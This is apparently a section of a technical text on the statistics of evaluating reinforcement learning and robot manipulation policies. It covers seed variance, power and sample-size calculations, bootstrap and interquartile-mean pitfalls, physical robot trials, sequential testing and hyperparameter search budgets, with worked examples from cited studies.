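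The statistical model for the result of training seed $s$ on map $m$ in repetition $r$ is

$$y_{smr} = \mu + a_s + b_m + (ab)_{sm} + e_{smr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_s$ is the effect of the training seed and $b_m$ the effect of the map. The term $(ab)_{sm}$ is present when a particular policy finds a particular map unusually easy or hard, and $e_{smr}$ is the luck that changes even when the same policy repeats the same map. With $n_s$ training runs, $n_m$ maps and $n_r$ repetitions, the variance of the average score is

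$$\text{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{\sigma_{seed}^2}{n_s} + \frac{\sigma_{seed \times map}^2}{n_s n_m} + \frac{\sigma_{luck}^2}{n_s n_m n_r}$$

The map effect is missing because both methods face the same maps, so it cancels out of the comparison.

More test episodes increase $n_m$ or $n_r$, which reduces the last two terms. Only more training runs reduce the first. For the agent without memory, Reveron-Fonseca estimated the three variances at 0.0032, 0.0184 and 0.1313. The formula then gives the following standard errors, which are the typical distances between a measured average and the true one.

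| Training runs | Tests per map | Test episodes in total | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 64 | 7.4 |
| 1 | 100 | 6,400 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 1 | 640 | 2.4 |

Ten runs with a total of 640 test episodes give a far more precise estimate than one run with 6,400. Even if testing on these maps were repeated without limit, an estimate from a single run would still have an error of 5.9 points.

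More testing helps when luck in the test episodes is the larger source of variation. Researchers sometimes reduce a learning curve to a yes-or-no result for whether the agent learned the task. Reveron-Fonseca counted an agent as having learned if it reached at least 75% success in two consecutive tests. Repeating those tests on the saved policies changed the result for 8 of the 30 agents with memory. Detecting a 10-point difference in the share of runs that learn would take 93 training seeds with one evaluation per saved policy, but 46 with three. The same extra testing helps less with the final success rate, where it reduces the seeds needed to detect a five-point difference from 43 to 36.

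A claim about maps outside the test set needs a further term, $\sigma_{map}^2 / n_m$, which more training runs cannot reduce. For the agent without memory, this term alone makes the 95% confidence interval wider than ±7 points, even with 64 maps. The same problem affects the tests of navigation agents in redecorated houses, which used 25 training runs for each type of agent but only five houses.

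### The number of runs for a given difference

Suppose the true average scores of two methods differ by $\Delta$, and single-run scores have standard deviation $\sigma$ under either method. With $n$ independent runs per method, the measured difference has a standard error of $\sqrt{2\sigma^2/n}$. In a two-sided test with a 5% error rate, the measured difference is statistically significant when it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

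The power of the test is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. A normally distributed value has an 80% chance of being no more than 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. For 80% power, the true difference must therefore be 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold:

$$\Delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}}$$

Solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

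Halving the difference therefore quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it. The threshold of 1.96 is for a known $\sigma$, but researchers have to estimate $\sigma$ from the same few runs. The t-test corrects for this with a higher threshold, 2.31 for two groups of five runs.

| True difference | Runs per method, simple formula | Runs per method, t-test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 4 | 6 |
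| 1 standard deviation | 16 | 17 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 64 | 64 |

Studies of pre-trained encoders commonly use five runs per method, which gives 79% power to detect a difference of two standard deviations but only 29% power to detect a difference of one.

In Hansen and colleagues' comparison on the Adroit task Pen, the from-scratch network with random shifts scored 74.8 ± 5.0 and the best frozen encoder scored 81.3 ± 4.0, with five seeds each. If those margins are standard deviations, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about zero to 13 points, so the data are compatible with both a tie and a large advantage for the frozen encoder. A study designed to detect the observed gap of 6.5 points would need about nine runs per method.

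The standard deviation in the formula must be the one between training runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for pre-trained models, warns against using the variation between test questions instead. With the variation between runs that it reports, detecting a five-point gain takes 16 runs per method and detecting a two-point gain takes about 100, which "almost nobody runs".

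Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, worked through the calculation for two versions of DDPG, a reinforcement learning algorithm, on a simulated running task. With five runs of each version, the average returns were 3,523 and 4,905, but the difference was not significant (t-test, p = 0.1). They calculated that five runs of each would have a 51% chance of missing a real difference of this size, and ten runs a 19% chance. With ten runs of each, the p-value fell to 0.0037. Their calculation is for a one-sided test, which checks for an advantage in only one direction and needs about a fifth fewer runs than the formula above gives.

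### When the usual assumptions fail

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained the TRPO algorithm ten times on the same running task, changing only the training seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves looked as if they came from two different algorithms. A t-test over the whole of training gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016.

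This example clearly shows that five-run averages can mislead, but one example can't establish how often they do. Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, and the difference between the groups will be significant in about six of them under a valid test at the 5% level. The p-value is also hard to interpret because it summarises a whole learning curve, and neighbouring points on the curve tend to rise and fall together.

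To measure how often such false alarms occur, Colas and colleagues repeatedly drew two random groups from 42 runs of one algorithm and tested for a difference between them. With five runs per group, Welch's t-test, which allows the two methods to have different spreads, gave a false alarm slightly more than 5% of the time. A bootstrap test, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed runs, gave one about 10% of the time. They also compared two sets of five runs of the same DDPG program, and both tests showed a significant difference.

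Colas and colleagues suspect that the t-test made extra errors because the scores seemed to have two peaks, unlike a normal distribution. The bootstrap has a more basic problem with small samples, because it can only redraw the runs it has. Its estimate of the variance of the average is $(n-1)/n$ times what it should be, which is one fifth too small for five runs. They advise against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs.

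Power calculations also become unreliable when the standard deviation comes from a small pilot study. According to Colas and colleagues, an estimate from five pilot runs is 6% too low on average, and an estimate 40% too low is not unusual. In one of their examples, an error of that size reduces the planned number of runs from 17 to 7. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs, more final runs than the calculation suggests, and a significance threshold below 5%. This is sound advice, but most studies of visual encoders use fewer than 20 runs in total.

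*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, compares results from 3 and 20 seeds in eight environments. In two of them, the confidence interval was wider with 20 runs than with 3, because the first three runs happened to have misleadingly similar scores. On average, the interval's relative width fell from about 90% with two runs to 40% with three and 22% with five. *CRAX* concludes that further seeds bring little benefit on most tasks. This may be true for estimating one method's score, but distinguishing two similar methods can take many more seeds.

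### Interquartile means and bootstrap intervals

Many benchmarks combine a few runs on each of many tasks. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, examined this practice on the 26 games of Atari 100k, where papers had usually reported the mean or median score across games. A few very high scores can dominate the mean, while the median can stay the same even if an agent scores zero on almost half the games.

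They recommend the interquartile mean. It pools the normalised scores of all runs on all tasks, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. If there are $K$ scores in ascending order $x_{(1)}, \ldots, x_{(K)}$, and $K$ is a multiple of four, then

$$\text{IQM} = \frac{2}{K}\sum_{i=K/4+1}^{3K/4} x_{(i)}$$

They estimate the uncertainty with a stratified bootstrap. If each game has $N$ runs, a program draws $N$ scores at random from each game's runs, with repeats allowed, then calculates the interquartile mean of all the drawn scores. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. "Stratified" means that every resample has the same number of runs from each game, so an easy game can't appear more often by chance.

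Agarwal and colleagues found that these intervals were reliable from about ten runs per game. This is consistent with the advice from Colas and colleagues, who studied one task at a time, because ten runs on each of 26 games provide 260 scores. But the intervals treat the games as fixed, so they don't include uncertainty about how a method would perform on other games.

To check how reliable published results were, researchers trained several algorithms 100 times per game and examined how much the scores would have varied with fewer runs. The published medians were often well above or below what a typical set of runs would give, and some conclusions changed. Kielak's version of Rainbow had a higher published median than the version by van Hasselt and colleagues, but this advantage did not hold up with 100 runs per game. Two other methods, CURL and SUNRISE, also appeared to beat van Hasselt's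 version, but mostly because they were scored differently, such as by the best result during training instead of the final one. More runs would not have removed the bias from this difference in scoring.

The interquartile mean is a poor choice when reliability matters. Five of the 25 DreamerV3 runs in the redecorated-house study never learned their task. If these were the five lowest scores, the interquartile mean would discard all of them, and the result would not show that the agent sometimes fails.

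### Three runs each for four encoders

The main HIVE-Bench results come from one training run per encoder, followed by 150 test episodes on each of 12 tasks. Liang and colleagues also trained the shared kitchen policy with three seeds for four of the encoders. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Encoder | Rank in main comparison | Seed 1 | Seed 42 | Seed 78 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
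| DINOv2 | 3 | 28.22 | 32.28 | 29.11 | 29.87 |
| VC-1 | 7 | 25.78 | 28.44 | 26.78 | 27.00 |
| RADIOv2.5 | 12 | 24.56 | 24.39 | 24.83 | 24.59 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 15 | 19.94 | 18.67 | 20.94 | 19.85 |

The main comparison uses the scores from seed 42, which gave DINOv2 its best result, 32.28%, and third place among the 20 encoders. If the other encoders' scores stayed the same, DINOv2 would rank fourth with its three-run mean and seventh with its seed 1 score of 28.22%. There is no sign that the researchers chose the seed to favour particular encoders, since it gave RADIOv2.5 and V-JEPA 2.1 their lowest scores.

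The four encoders finished in the same order in all three runs. If they were equally good, the chance of this would be 1 in 576. But the mean scores of these four encoders are 2.4 to 4.7 points apart from one rank to the next. In the main comparison, the encoders ranked third to seventh are all within four points of one another, so their order could easily change with new seeds.

The standard deviations that Liang and colleagues report are slightly too low for planning another study, because they divide the sum of the squared deviations by three instead of two. With the usual correction, DINOv2's standard deviation rises from 1.74 to 2.13 points, and the combined estimate for the four encoders is 1.4 points.

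RADIOv2.5's three scores differ by less than half a point. With 1,800 test episodes per run, chance in testing alone should give each score a standard error of about one point. The close agreement is therefore probably a coincidence, like the narrow three-run intervals in *CRAX*, and RADIOv2.5 is unlikely to be much more stable than the others.

### Using the same seeds for both methods

Researchers can sometimes get more from the same number of runs by giving both methods the same seeds and analysing the difference for each seed. If a seed that is lucky for one method is also lucky for the other, the shared luck cancels out. For two methods with standard deviation $\sigma$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between scores with the same seed, the variance of the average difference is

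$$\text{Var}(\bar{d}) = \frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}$$

The number of runs then falls to about $16(1-\rho)(\sigma/\Delta)^2$. A correlation of 0.9 would reduce the number of runs by nine tenths, but pairing saves no runs if the correlation is zero and requires more runs than independent seeds if it is negative.

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, tested the effect of pairing seeds in a simulated economy where a learning government sets taxes with or without a basic income. Over 22 shared seeds, the correlations between the two versions ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, depending on the government's objective and the outcome. In one comparison, basic income lowered a measure of wealth inequality by 0.039. The 95% interval for this change was −0.052 to −0.027 when the runs were paired by seed, but −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero, when the same runs were treated as independent.

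Such high correlations are less likely between a frozen encoder and one trained from scratch. Sharma's two versions use the same learning algorithm and differ only in one policy tool, so a given seed probably leads both to similar tax systems. In visuomotor learning, different networks use the seed's random numbers differently. In reinforcement learning they also take different actions, so their experience soon diverges. Agarwal and colleagues found that scores barely correlated even between runs with identical seeds.

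The grid-world agents' final success rates had standard deviations across seeds of 8.7 points with memory and 8.2 without. If the two rates were independent, their difference would have a standard deviation of 12.0 points. Reveron-Fonseca calculated that detecting a five-point gap would take 43 seeds, which implies a standard deviation of 11.7, so pairing barely reduced the number of seeds needed.

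HIVE-Bench also used shared seeds in its repeated runs. The scores of DINOv2 and VC-1 rose and fell together across the three seeds, with DINOv2 ahead by 2.44, 3.84 and 2.33 points. A paired t-test gives p = 0.03, compared with 0.13 for an unpaired one. But V-JEPA 2.1 did worst with the seed that was best for DINOv2, so pairing those two models would increase the uncertainty. Three seeds are too few to tell whether either pattern is real.

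Pairing also has a drawback when there are few runs. With three pairs, the t-test's threshold is 4.30, compared with 2.78 for two independent groups of three. Researchers should choose the analysis before they see the scores, because picking whichever test gives the lower p-value raises the rate of false alarms. Sharing demonstrations and test scenes is more clearly worthwhile, because it has no drawback and prevents one method from getting the easier scenes.

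### Runs that never learn

Some methods either learn a task or fail completely. On the puck-pushing task, Williams and Polydoros report that the agent with a frozen VC-1 encoder learned in one run out of five, while an agent with a version of DINOv2 that gave the policy some additional features learned in three.

Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance would produce a split at least this uneven. Four of the ten runs succeeded in total. If the encoder made no difference, any four of the ten would be equally likely to be the successful ones, which gives 210 combinations. In 50 of them, VC-1 has one success and DINOv2 three, and in another 50 the numbers are reversed. In 10 more, all four successes belong to the same encoder. The p-value is therefore

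$$p = \frac{50 + 50 + 10}{210} \approx 0.52$$

The result is compatible with both no difference between the encoders and a large one, because five runs give very little information about a success probability. The 95% interval for one success in five runs extends from about 1% to 72%. With five runs per encoder, the test can reach p < 0.05 only if the encoders differ by at least four successes. Detecting a difference between true probabilities of 20% and 60% with 80% power would take more than 20 runs per encoder.

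A mean with a standard deviation hides this pattern. In a simplified case where every run that learns ends at 100% success and every other run at 0%, one success in five gives a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of 45 points, and three in five give 60% and 55 points. The half-standard-deviation bands that Williams and Polydoros plot would extend from −2% to 42%, which includes impossible values, and from 33% to 87%, which does not contain the result of any run.

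Methods with the same mean can also differ greatly in practical value. If one method produces five policies that each succeed in 20% of episodes, and another produces one perfect policy and four that always fail, both average 20%. An engineer with a simulator could train the second method several times and keep the policy that works, but retraining the first would never produce a good one. If each run of the second method has a 20% chance of learning the task, five runs give a 67% chance of at least one good policy.

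Williams and Polydoros plot individual runs for one version of DINOv2. In the worst runs, a large share of units stayed nearly inactive throughout training, and such failures were more common with pre-trained encoders than with the one trained from scratch. The from-scratch agent may therefore lead on this task partly because more of its runs learn at all. The inactive units could be a cause of failure or just a symptom. Plotting every run and counting those that learned would separate differences in how often agents learn from differences in how well the successful policies perform.

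### The cost of a reliable ranking

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that reliable rankings often require more runs than are practical for researchers. They ran eight algorithms about 334,000 times each on 14 simple reinforcement learning environments and treated the results as the true distribution of scores. They then sampled from these results to simulate 1,000 studies at each of several sizes, from 10 to 1,000 runs per algorithm and environment.

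Identifying the best algorithm took hundreds or even thousands of runs when the leading algorithms performed similarly, but far fewer when they were well separated. The reliability of the bootstrap intervals depended on how the score weighted the environments, and some weightings required about 100 runs for reliable intervals. Jordan and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't trust bootstrap intervals from fewer than 100 runs on general benchmarks.

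Some comparisons can need fewer runs than these numbers suggest. Jordan and colleagues compared up to eight algorithms at once and corrected for the number of intervals, which widens each one. They also counted two algorithms as different only if their intervals did not overlap. For two equally variable methods, this rule requires a measured gap about 1.4 times as large as a direct test of the difference does, which is equivalent to needing about twice as many runs. A study that compares one frozen encoder with one from-scratch network, both chosen in advance, can use the direct test.

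Small differences take many runs to confirm. DINOv2 leads DINOv3 by 1.06 points in the main HIVE-Bench comparison on kitchen tasks. With a standard deviation of 1.4 points between runs, detecting a true gap of this size would take about 28 runs per encoder. One run takes 18.4 hours for DINOv2 and 16.6 hours for DINOv3 on four graphics processors, so the experiment would occupy all four for 41 days. Few engineers would consider one extra success per hundred attempts worth that much computing. The 24-point gap between the best and worst encoders, however, is 17 times the standard deviation, so more runs would be very unlikely to reverse it.

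Frozen encoders with stored features can make repetition much cheaper, and a study can take advantage of this by using unequal numbers of runs. For a fixed budget and equal standard deviations, the most precise comparison has

$$\frac{n_{frozen}}{n_{scratch}} = \sqrt{\frac{c_{scratch}}{c_{frozen}}}$$

where $c$ is the cost of one run. In the Adroit timings by Hansen and colleagues, a training iteration was 88 times faster with stored features, so the best ratio is about nine to one. Adding 40 frozen runs to a study with five of each would take less training time than one more from-scratch run. It would make the comparison as precise as a study with nine runs of each. Testing the extra policies also takes time, however, and could easily cost more than training them.

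Jordan and colleagues mainly recommend spending less effort on ranking algorithms and more on testing hypotheses about how they work. In their example, an agent explores a small simulated building with four rooms. They tested whether different exploration methods improve the agent's decisions everywhere or only in the places it visits often. Methods that started some episodes in rarely visited places improved its decisions over more of the building. Measuring only the return from the usual starting point would have missed this. They still used 100 runs per method, which was practical because the environment was so small. For large systems that researchers can train only once, Jordan and colleagues suggest saving the agent partway through training, trying different changes for a short time, and restoring the saved state after each.

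Reveron-Fonseca's memory experiment shows why testing a hypothesis about the cause of a result can add more than running extra seeds. The agent with memory beat the agent without it by 25 points on average and was ahead on 29 of 30 seeds, so chance was not a plausible explanation. But memory also allowed the agent to count its steps, which is useful because the reward falls with time and the episode ends after 32 steps. A larger agent without memory succeeded in 65.1% of episodes on new maps. When Reveron-Fonseca gave this agent the current step number as an extra input, its success rate rose to 91.7%, close to the 95.0% of the agent with memory. This test used 10 to 20 seeds per version, fewer than the original comparison. More runs of the original two agents would have measured the gap more precisely, but would not have shown that most of it came from knowing the step number.

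## Trials on physical robots

Nearly all the results so far come from simulators, which can repeat an episode thousands of times and render clean images. A physical robot faces sensor noise, glare and shadows that a simulator only approximates, and its grippers and joints wear during the tests. The difference matters especially for frozen encoders, because most of them were trained on real photographs, and simulated images may put them at a disadvantage that they wouldn't have with a real camera.

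Researchers run few physical trials because a person has to rebuild the scene after each one and large policies are slow to run. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock et al., 2025) puts the usual number at 10 to 60 trials per policy and setting. Because of the time and labor involved, *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* tested only five of its nine encoders on a physical arm.

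### An interval for a success count

If a policy succeeds in $k$ of $n$ independent trials, the observed success rate is $\hat{p} = k/n$. The Wilson interval gives a range of true success rates that are compatible with this count:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 95% confidence, $z$ is 1.96. The simpler textbook formula, $\hat{p} \pm z\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$, fails when the observed success rate is near 0% or 100%. After 50 failures in 50 trials, it gives an interval of zero width at 0%, which would mean success is impossible, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 7%.

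| Successes | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 24% to 76% |
| 10 of 20 | 30% to 70% |
| 25 of 50 | 37% to 63% |
| 50 of 100 | 40% to 60% |
| 150 of 300 | 44% to 56% |

Comparing two policies takes more trials than measuring one. The result of a single trial has a variance of $p(1-p)$, so the sample-size formula for training runs also applies to trials. Detecting a true difference $\Delta$ with 80% power takes about

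$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\Delta^2}$$

trials per policy. For success rates near 50%, this is about 44 trials for a gap of 30 percentage points, 100 for 20 points and 400 for 10 points.

### Twenty trials per method

Hansen and colleagues trained policies by behaviour cloning for two tasks on an xArm 7 robot arm with one fixed camera. In Reach, the arm moves an object it already holds to a blue target. In Pick, it lifts a red prism above a set height. A program decided whether each trial had succeeded, so the researchers' expectations could not bias the scoring. The table gives success rates in percent.

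| Task | Demonstrations | From scratch, no shifts | From scratch, with shifts | Best of PVR, MVP and R3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 10 | 80 ± 0 | 85 ± 5 | 90 ± 10 |
| Pick | 20 | 25 ± 5 | 55 ± 5 | 35 ± 15 |

The paper describes "20 trials per method per task, across 2 random seeds", which could mean 20 trials in total or 20 per seed. The margins suggest 20 in total. If each margin is half the gap between the two seeds, the frozen encoder's 35 ± 15 on Pick means that one seed scored 20% and the other 50%. Working out the other entries in the same way gives twelve scores, all multiples of 10%. Ten trials per seed can only produce multiples of 10%, whereas with 20 per seed, about half the scores would be odd multiples of 5%, such as 45%.

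On Pick, the from-scratch network with random shifts succeeded 11 times out of 20 and the best frozen encoder 7 times. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.34, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from a 10-point lead for the frozen encoder to a 46-point lead for learning from scratch. The from-scratch network would have needed 15 successes to reach p < 0.05. The 30-point gain from random shifts is not significant at that level either (p = 0.11). On Reach, the two methods differ by one success, which choosing the best of three encoders could easily explain.

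Real camera images should reduce any handicap from pre-training on photographs, but Hansen and colleagues interpret the Pick result as a sign that some of the handicap remains. Twenty trials per method are too few to settle this, but they do rule out a very large advantage for frozen encoders on Pick.

### Three hundred trials per encoder

Liang and colleagues ran a larger test with three of the encoders from HIVE-Bench. For each encoder, they trained one policy to perform three tasks on a two-armed ARX A7 robot, using 50 demonstrations per task. The policies also received the positions of the robot's joints and grippers. Each policy had 100 trials per task, so each percentage below is also the number of successful trials.

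| Task | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | DINOv2 minus DINOv3 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cube in a drawer | 42 | 32 | 17 | 10 (−3 to 23) |
| Put two cubes on a plate | 31 | 27 | 11 | 4 (−9 to 17) |
| Grab a stick | 76 | 64 | 23 | 12 (−1 to 25) |
| Average | 49.67 | 41.00 | 17.00 | 8.67 (1 to 16) |

No single task separates DINOv2 from DINOv3. On the drawer task, a gap of 42 against 32 gives p = 0.14. The average over the tasks is more precise. If $p_{A,t}$ and $p_{B,t}$ are the two success rates on task $t$, the standard error of the average difference is

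$$SE = \frac{1}{3}\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{3} \frac{p_{A,t}(1-p_{A,t}) + p_{B,t}(1-p_{B,t})}{100}}$$

The standard error of the difference is 3.8 points, so the difference of 8.67 points is 2.3 standard errors from zero (p = 0.02). The evidence is still modest, because three encoders allow three comparisons. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons, would lower it to 0.017, and this result would just miss it. CLIP is clearly worse than both other encoders, 24 points behind DINOv3 with a 95% interval of 17 to 31.

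These intervals apply only to the three trained policies, because Liang and colleagues report no repeated training for the physical robot. If new training runs had a standard deviation above about 1.6 points, a 95% interval for the difference between the DINOv2 and DINOv3 encoders would include zero. The repeated runs in the simulated kitchen varied by about that much. The experiment also has no policy trained from scratch, so it helps in choosing a pre-trained encoder but not in choosing between pre-training and learning from scratch.

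### Blinded trials at the Toyota Research Institute

A person who knows which policy is running can influence a trial without meaning to, for example by letting the one they favour run slightly longer before stopping it. Conditions also change over time, so if one policy has all its trials in the morning and the other in the afternoon, a change in the light could look like a difference in skill.

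Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues (2025), in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, guarded against both problems in 1,800 physical trials at the Toyota Research Institute. They ran the trials in bundles, in which every policy attempted the task once from the same starting scene, in random order. The person running each trial didn't know which policy was active, and rebuilt the scene by moving the objects until the live camera picture matched a stored image laid over it. Each policy had 50 trials per task and condition. Other staff rechecked about 27% of a larger set of nearly 2,700 trials and disagreed with the recorded success in 2.3% of those they rechecked.

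The study compares two ways of training a policy for two-armed manipulation. One pre-trains the policy on about 1,700 hours of robot demonstrations from hundreds of tasks, then fine-tunes it on a single task. The other, which the researchers call training from scratch, uses only that task's demonstrations. Both use the same architecture, with a pre-trained CLIP vision encoder that is updated during training. "From scratch" appears to mean without robot pre-training, so the comparison doesn't measure the value of pre-trained vision.

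The fine-tuned policies had higher success rates when the researchers pooled results across tasks, both for three tasks from the pre-training data and for five new ones. The new tasks were long. One took up to three minutes and involved coring and slicing an apple, wiping the knife and putting it away. When the new tasks were considered individually, the difference in success rate was statistically clear on only two of the five. The researchers therefore also counted how many steps of each task the robot completed, which distinguishes a robot that fails at the last step from one that never moves. On this measure, the fine-tuned policy was clearly better on four of the five.

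Pre-training also reduced the number of demonstrations needed for a new task. On a breakfast-table-setting task, a policy fine-tuned on 15% of the 229 demonstrations outperformed the single-task policy trained on all of them, which never succeeded in 50 trials. In simulation, fine-tuning needed less than 30% of the data to match the single-task policies. As with compute, this saving has to be weighed against what pre-training used. The institute collected 64,262 demonstrations for pre-training and added public robot data. At 195 demonstrations saved per task, it would take about 330 tasks to offset the institute's own demonstrations alone.

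The evidence on robustness is stronger in simulation than on physical robots. In simulation, the fine-tuned policy clearly beat the single-task policy on 3 of 16 tasks under normal conditions and on 10 of 16 with changed lighting, textures and camera positions. On the physical robots, it also did better overall with unfamiliar objects or at a different robot station. But it was clearly better in only two of the five individual comparisons under those changed conditions, against two of three under normal conditions, so the physical trials don't show its advantage growing.

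A low learning rate and a coding error complicate the comparison. The single-task policies used the same learning rate as fine-tuning, a fifteenth of the pre-training rate, which may not suit a policy head that starts from random weights. However, they got 100,000 updates on the physical tasks, compared with 30,000 for fine-tuning. Barreiros and colleagues also found after the trials that a coding error had scaled some pre-training data wrongly. In a smaller simulated check, the error appeared to have little effect under normal conditions and to slightly hurt the pre-trained policy under changed ones.

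Their intervals, like those for the ARX robot, leave out the variation between training runs, which they say would be very expensive to measure. Several of the effects they found appeared only with more trials than usual, so they warn that many robotics papers may be measuring noise.

### Agreement with simulation

The three encoders tested on the ARX robot ranked in the same order as in both simulated suites of HIVE-Bench. This only modestly supports the simulated ranking, because three encoders would match a given order by chance one time in six, and CLIP had been near the bottom in both suites. DINOv2's lead over DINOv3 also varied, from 1 point in the simulated kitchen to about 9 on the physical robot and 19 on the simulated two-armed tasks.

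*Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* compared success rates on a real robot with how well each encoder's features predicted scene properties in simulation. The tasks were putting a carrot on a plate and stacking cubes with an xArm6, using 100 demonstrations per task and a camera position and table covering chosen to resemble the simulator. The two measures were correlated, and the paper describes the correlation as comparable to the simulated one, which was 0.69. With only five encoders, a correlation of 0.69 has a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 0.98, so the result is encouraging but uncertain.

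Two of the Toyota tasks show how much results in simulation and on hardware can differ, even when the starting scenes match. The table gives success rates in percent. In the last column, a physical trial counts as a failure if it took longer than the simulator's time limit.

| Task and policy | Simulation | Physical robot | Physical robot, simulator's time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiwi, single-task | 13.5 | 44 | 20 |
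| Kiwi, pre-trained only | 2 | 20 | 4 |
| Kiwi, fine-tuned | 9 | 82 | 70 |
| Mug, single-task | 37.5 | 84 | 46 |
| Mug, pre-trained only | 48.5 | 56 | 28 |
| Mug, fine-tuned | 46.5 | 88 | 50 |

In simulation, the single-task policy was slightly better than the fine-tuned one at putting a kiwi in the centre of the table, but chance could explain the gap. On the physical robot, the fine-tuned policy led by 38 points, far more than chance would produce. At turning a mug the right way up, the policy with pre-training alone beat the single-task policy by 11 points in simulation (p = 0.03, uncorrected for multiple comparisons) but lost to it by 28 points on the physical robot.

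The time limit explains much of the difference between scores in simulation and on the physical robot. The person running a physical trial stopped it only when the robot had succeeded, become dangerous or stopped making progress, so the robot had time to recover from mistakes. Applying the simulator's limit to the physical trials brings the mug scores much closer, although the single-task policy still leads the pre-trained one. The limit doesn't explain the kiwi result, where the pre-trained and fine-tuned policies often failed to start moving in simulation but hardly paused on the physical robot. Barreiros and colleagues had not found the cause.

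### Stopping once the evidence suffices

A fixed plan of 50 trials wastes effort if one policy is obviously better after 15. But testing repeatedly as results come in, or adding ten more trials and testing again if the result is still unclear after 50, raises the chance of a false positive. An evaluator who tests after every 10 trials, up to 50, and stops at the first p < 0.05 will wrongly find a difference between two equal policies roughly 14% of the time instead of 5%.

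Sequential tests allow repeated looks by setting stricter conditions for each one. Snyder and colleagues developed one called STEP. The evaluator first chooses an error rate $\alpha$ and a maximum number of trials per policy, $N_{max}$. A program then goes through every possible pair of success counts after each trial and decides which of them justify stopping. For two equally good policies with any success rate $p$, the rules must satisfy

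$$P(\text{B wrongly declared better by trial } n) \leq \frac{n\,\alpha}{N_{max}}$$

At each step, the program makes the set of stopping results as large as this limit allows. It does this before the first trial, so the evaluator only has to look up the current counts.

The table shows how many trials per policy STEP needed in five comparisons. The first four are on physical robots and the last is simulated.

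| Comparison | Success rates | Maximum | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, less and more training | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 |
| Cleaning a spill, unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 |
| Carrot on a plate, two mixes of scenes | 59% and 68% | 100 | no decision |
| Carrot on a plate, two policies | 68% and 76% | 100 | no decision |
| Eggplant in a basket, two policies | 40% and 56% | 500 | 131 |

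For the towel task, STEP would have reached a decision after 19 trials of each policy instead of 50. Raising the maximum from 50 to 500 trials would have delayed the decision only to trial 23, so a high maximum adds few trials when the gap between policies is large. STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests, mostly in difficult comparisons. In the two easy comparisons on physical robots, another sequential test finished a trial or two sooner.

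Small differences take many trials to detect, whichever test is used. Confirming the 8-point gap between the two carrot policies would take about 500 trials of each, by the sample-size formula. Early stopping tends to exaggerate the measured gap, because a test is more likely to stop when the leading policy has been lucky. An engineer who needs to know how much better a policy is, not just which one to use, should continue testing past the stopping point.

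Sequential testing doesn't account for variation between training runs either, but researchers can capture this variation by dividing the same number of physical trials among policies from separate training runs. If success rates are near 50% and vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, 100 trials of a single policy estimate the method's average success rate with a standard error of 7.1 points. Running 20 trials on each of five policies reduces the standard error to 5.5 points.

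## Tuning budgets, audits of papers and reporting standards

A score also depends on hyperparameters, the settings such as the learning rate that researchers choose before training. If they try fifty settings for a new method and only the defaults for the baseline, the new method gets fifty chances to score well, compared with one for the baseline. Running more training seeds doesn't correct this, because it gives a more precise estimate of how the chosen settings perform but doesn't find better ones.

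### How the best score grows with the search

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed plotting the best score a researcher should expect against the number of settings tried. Suppose a search picks settings at random and each one gives a score $V$. The best of $n$ scores is at most $v$ only if all $n$ are, which has probability $P(V \le v)^n$. Subtracting the probability that all $n$ scores are below $v$ leaves the probability that the best score is exactly $v$. The expected best score is therefore

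$$E[V_n^*] = \sum_{v} v\left(P(V \le v)^n - P(V < v)^n\right)$$

Researchers can estimate these probabilities from the settings they tried during development, so the curve requires no extra training. The formula assumes that each setting is chosen independently, so it doesn't apply to tuning by hand, where each choice depends on earlier results.

In an invented example, researchers try ten random settings for each of two methods. With a frozen encoder, five settings reach 58% success and five reach 62%. With a network trained from scratch, eight settings reach 30% and two reach 75%. The probability that the first five settings for the from-scratch network all reach 30% is $0.8^5$, or 33%, so its expected best score after five settings is $0.33 \times 30 + 0.67 \times 75$, or about 60%.

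| Settings tried | Frozen encoder (%) | From scratch (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 39.0 |
| 2 | 61.0 | 46.2 |
| 5 | 61.9 | 60.3 |
| 6 | 61.9 | 63.2 |
| 10 | 62.0 | 70.2 |

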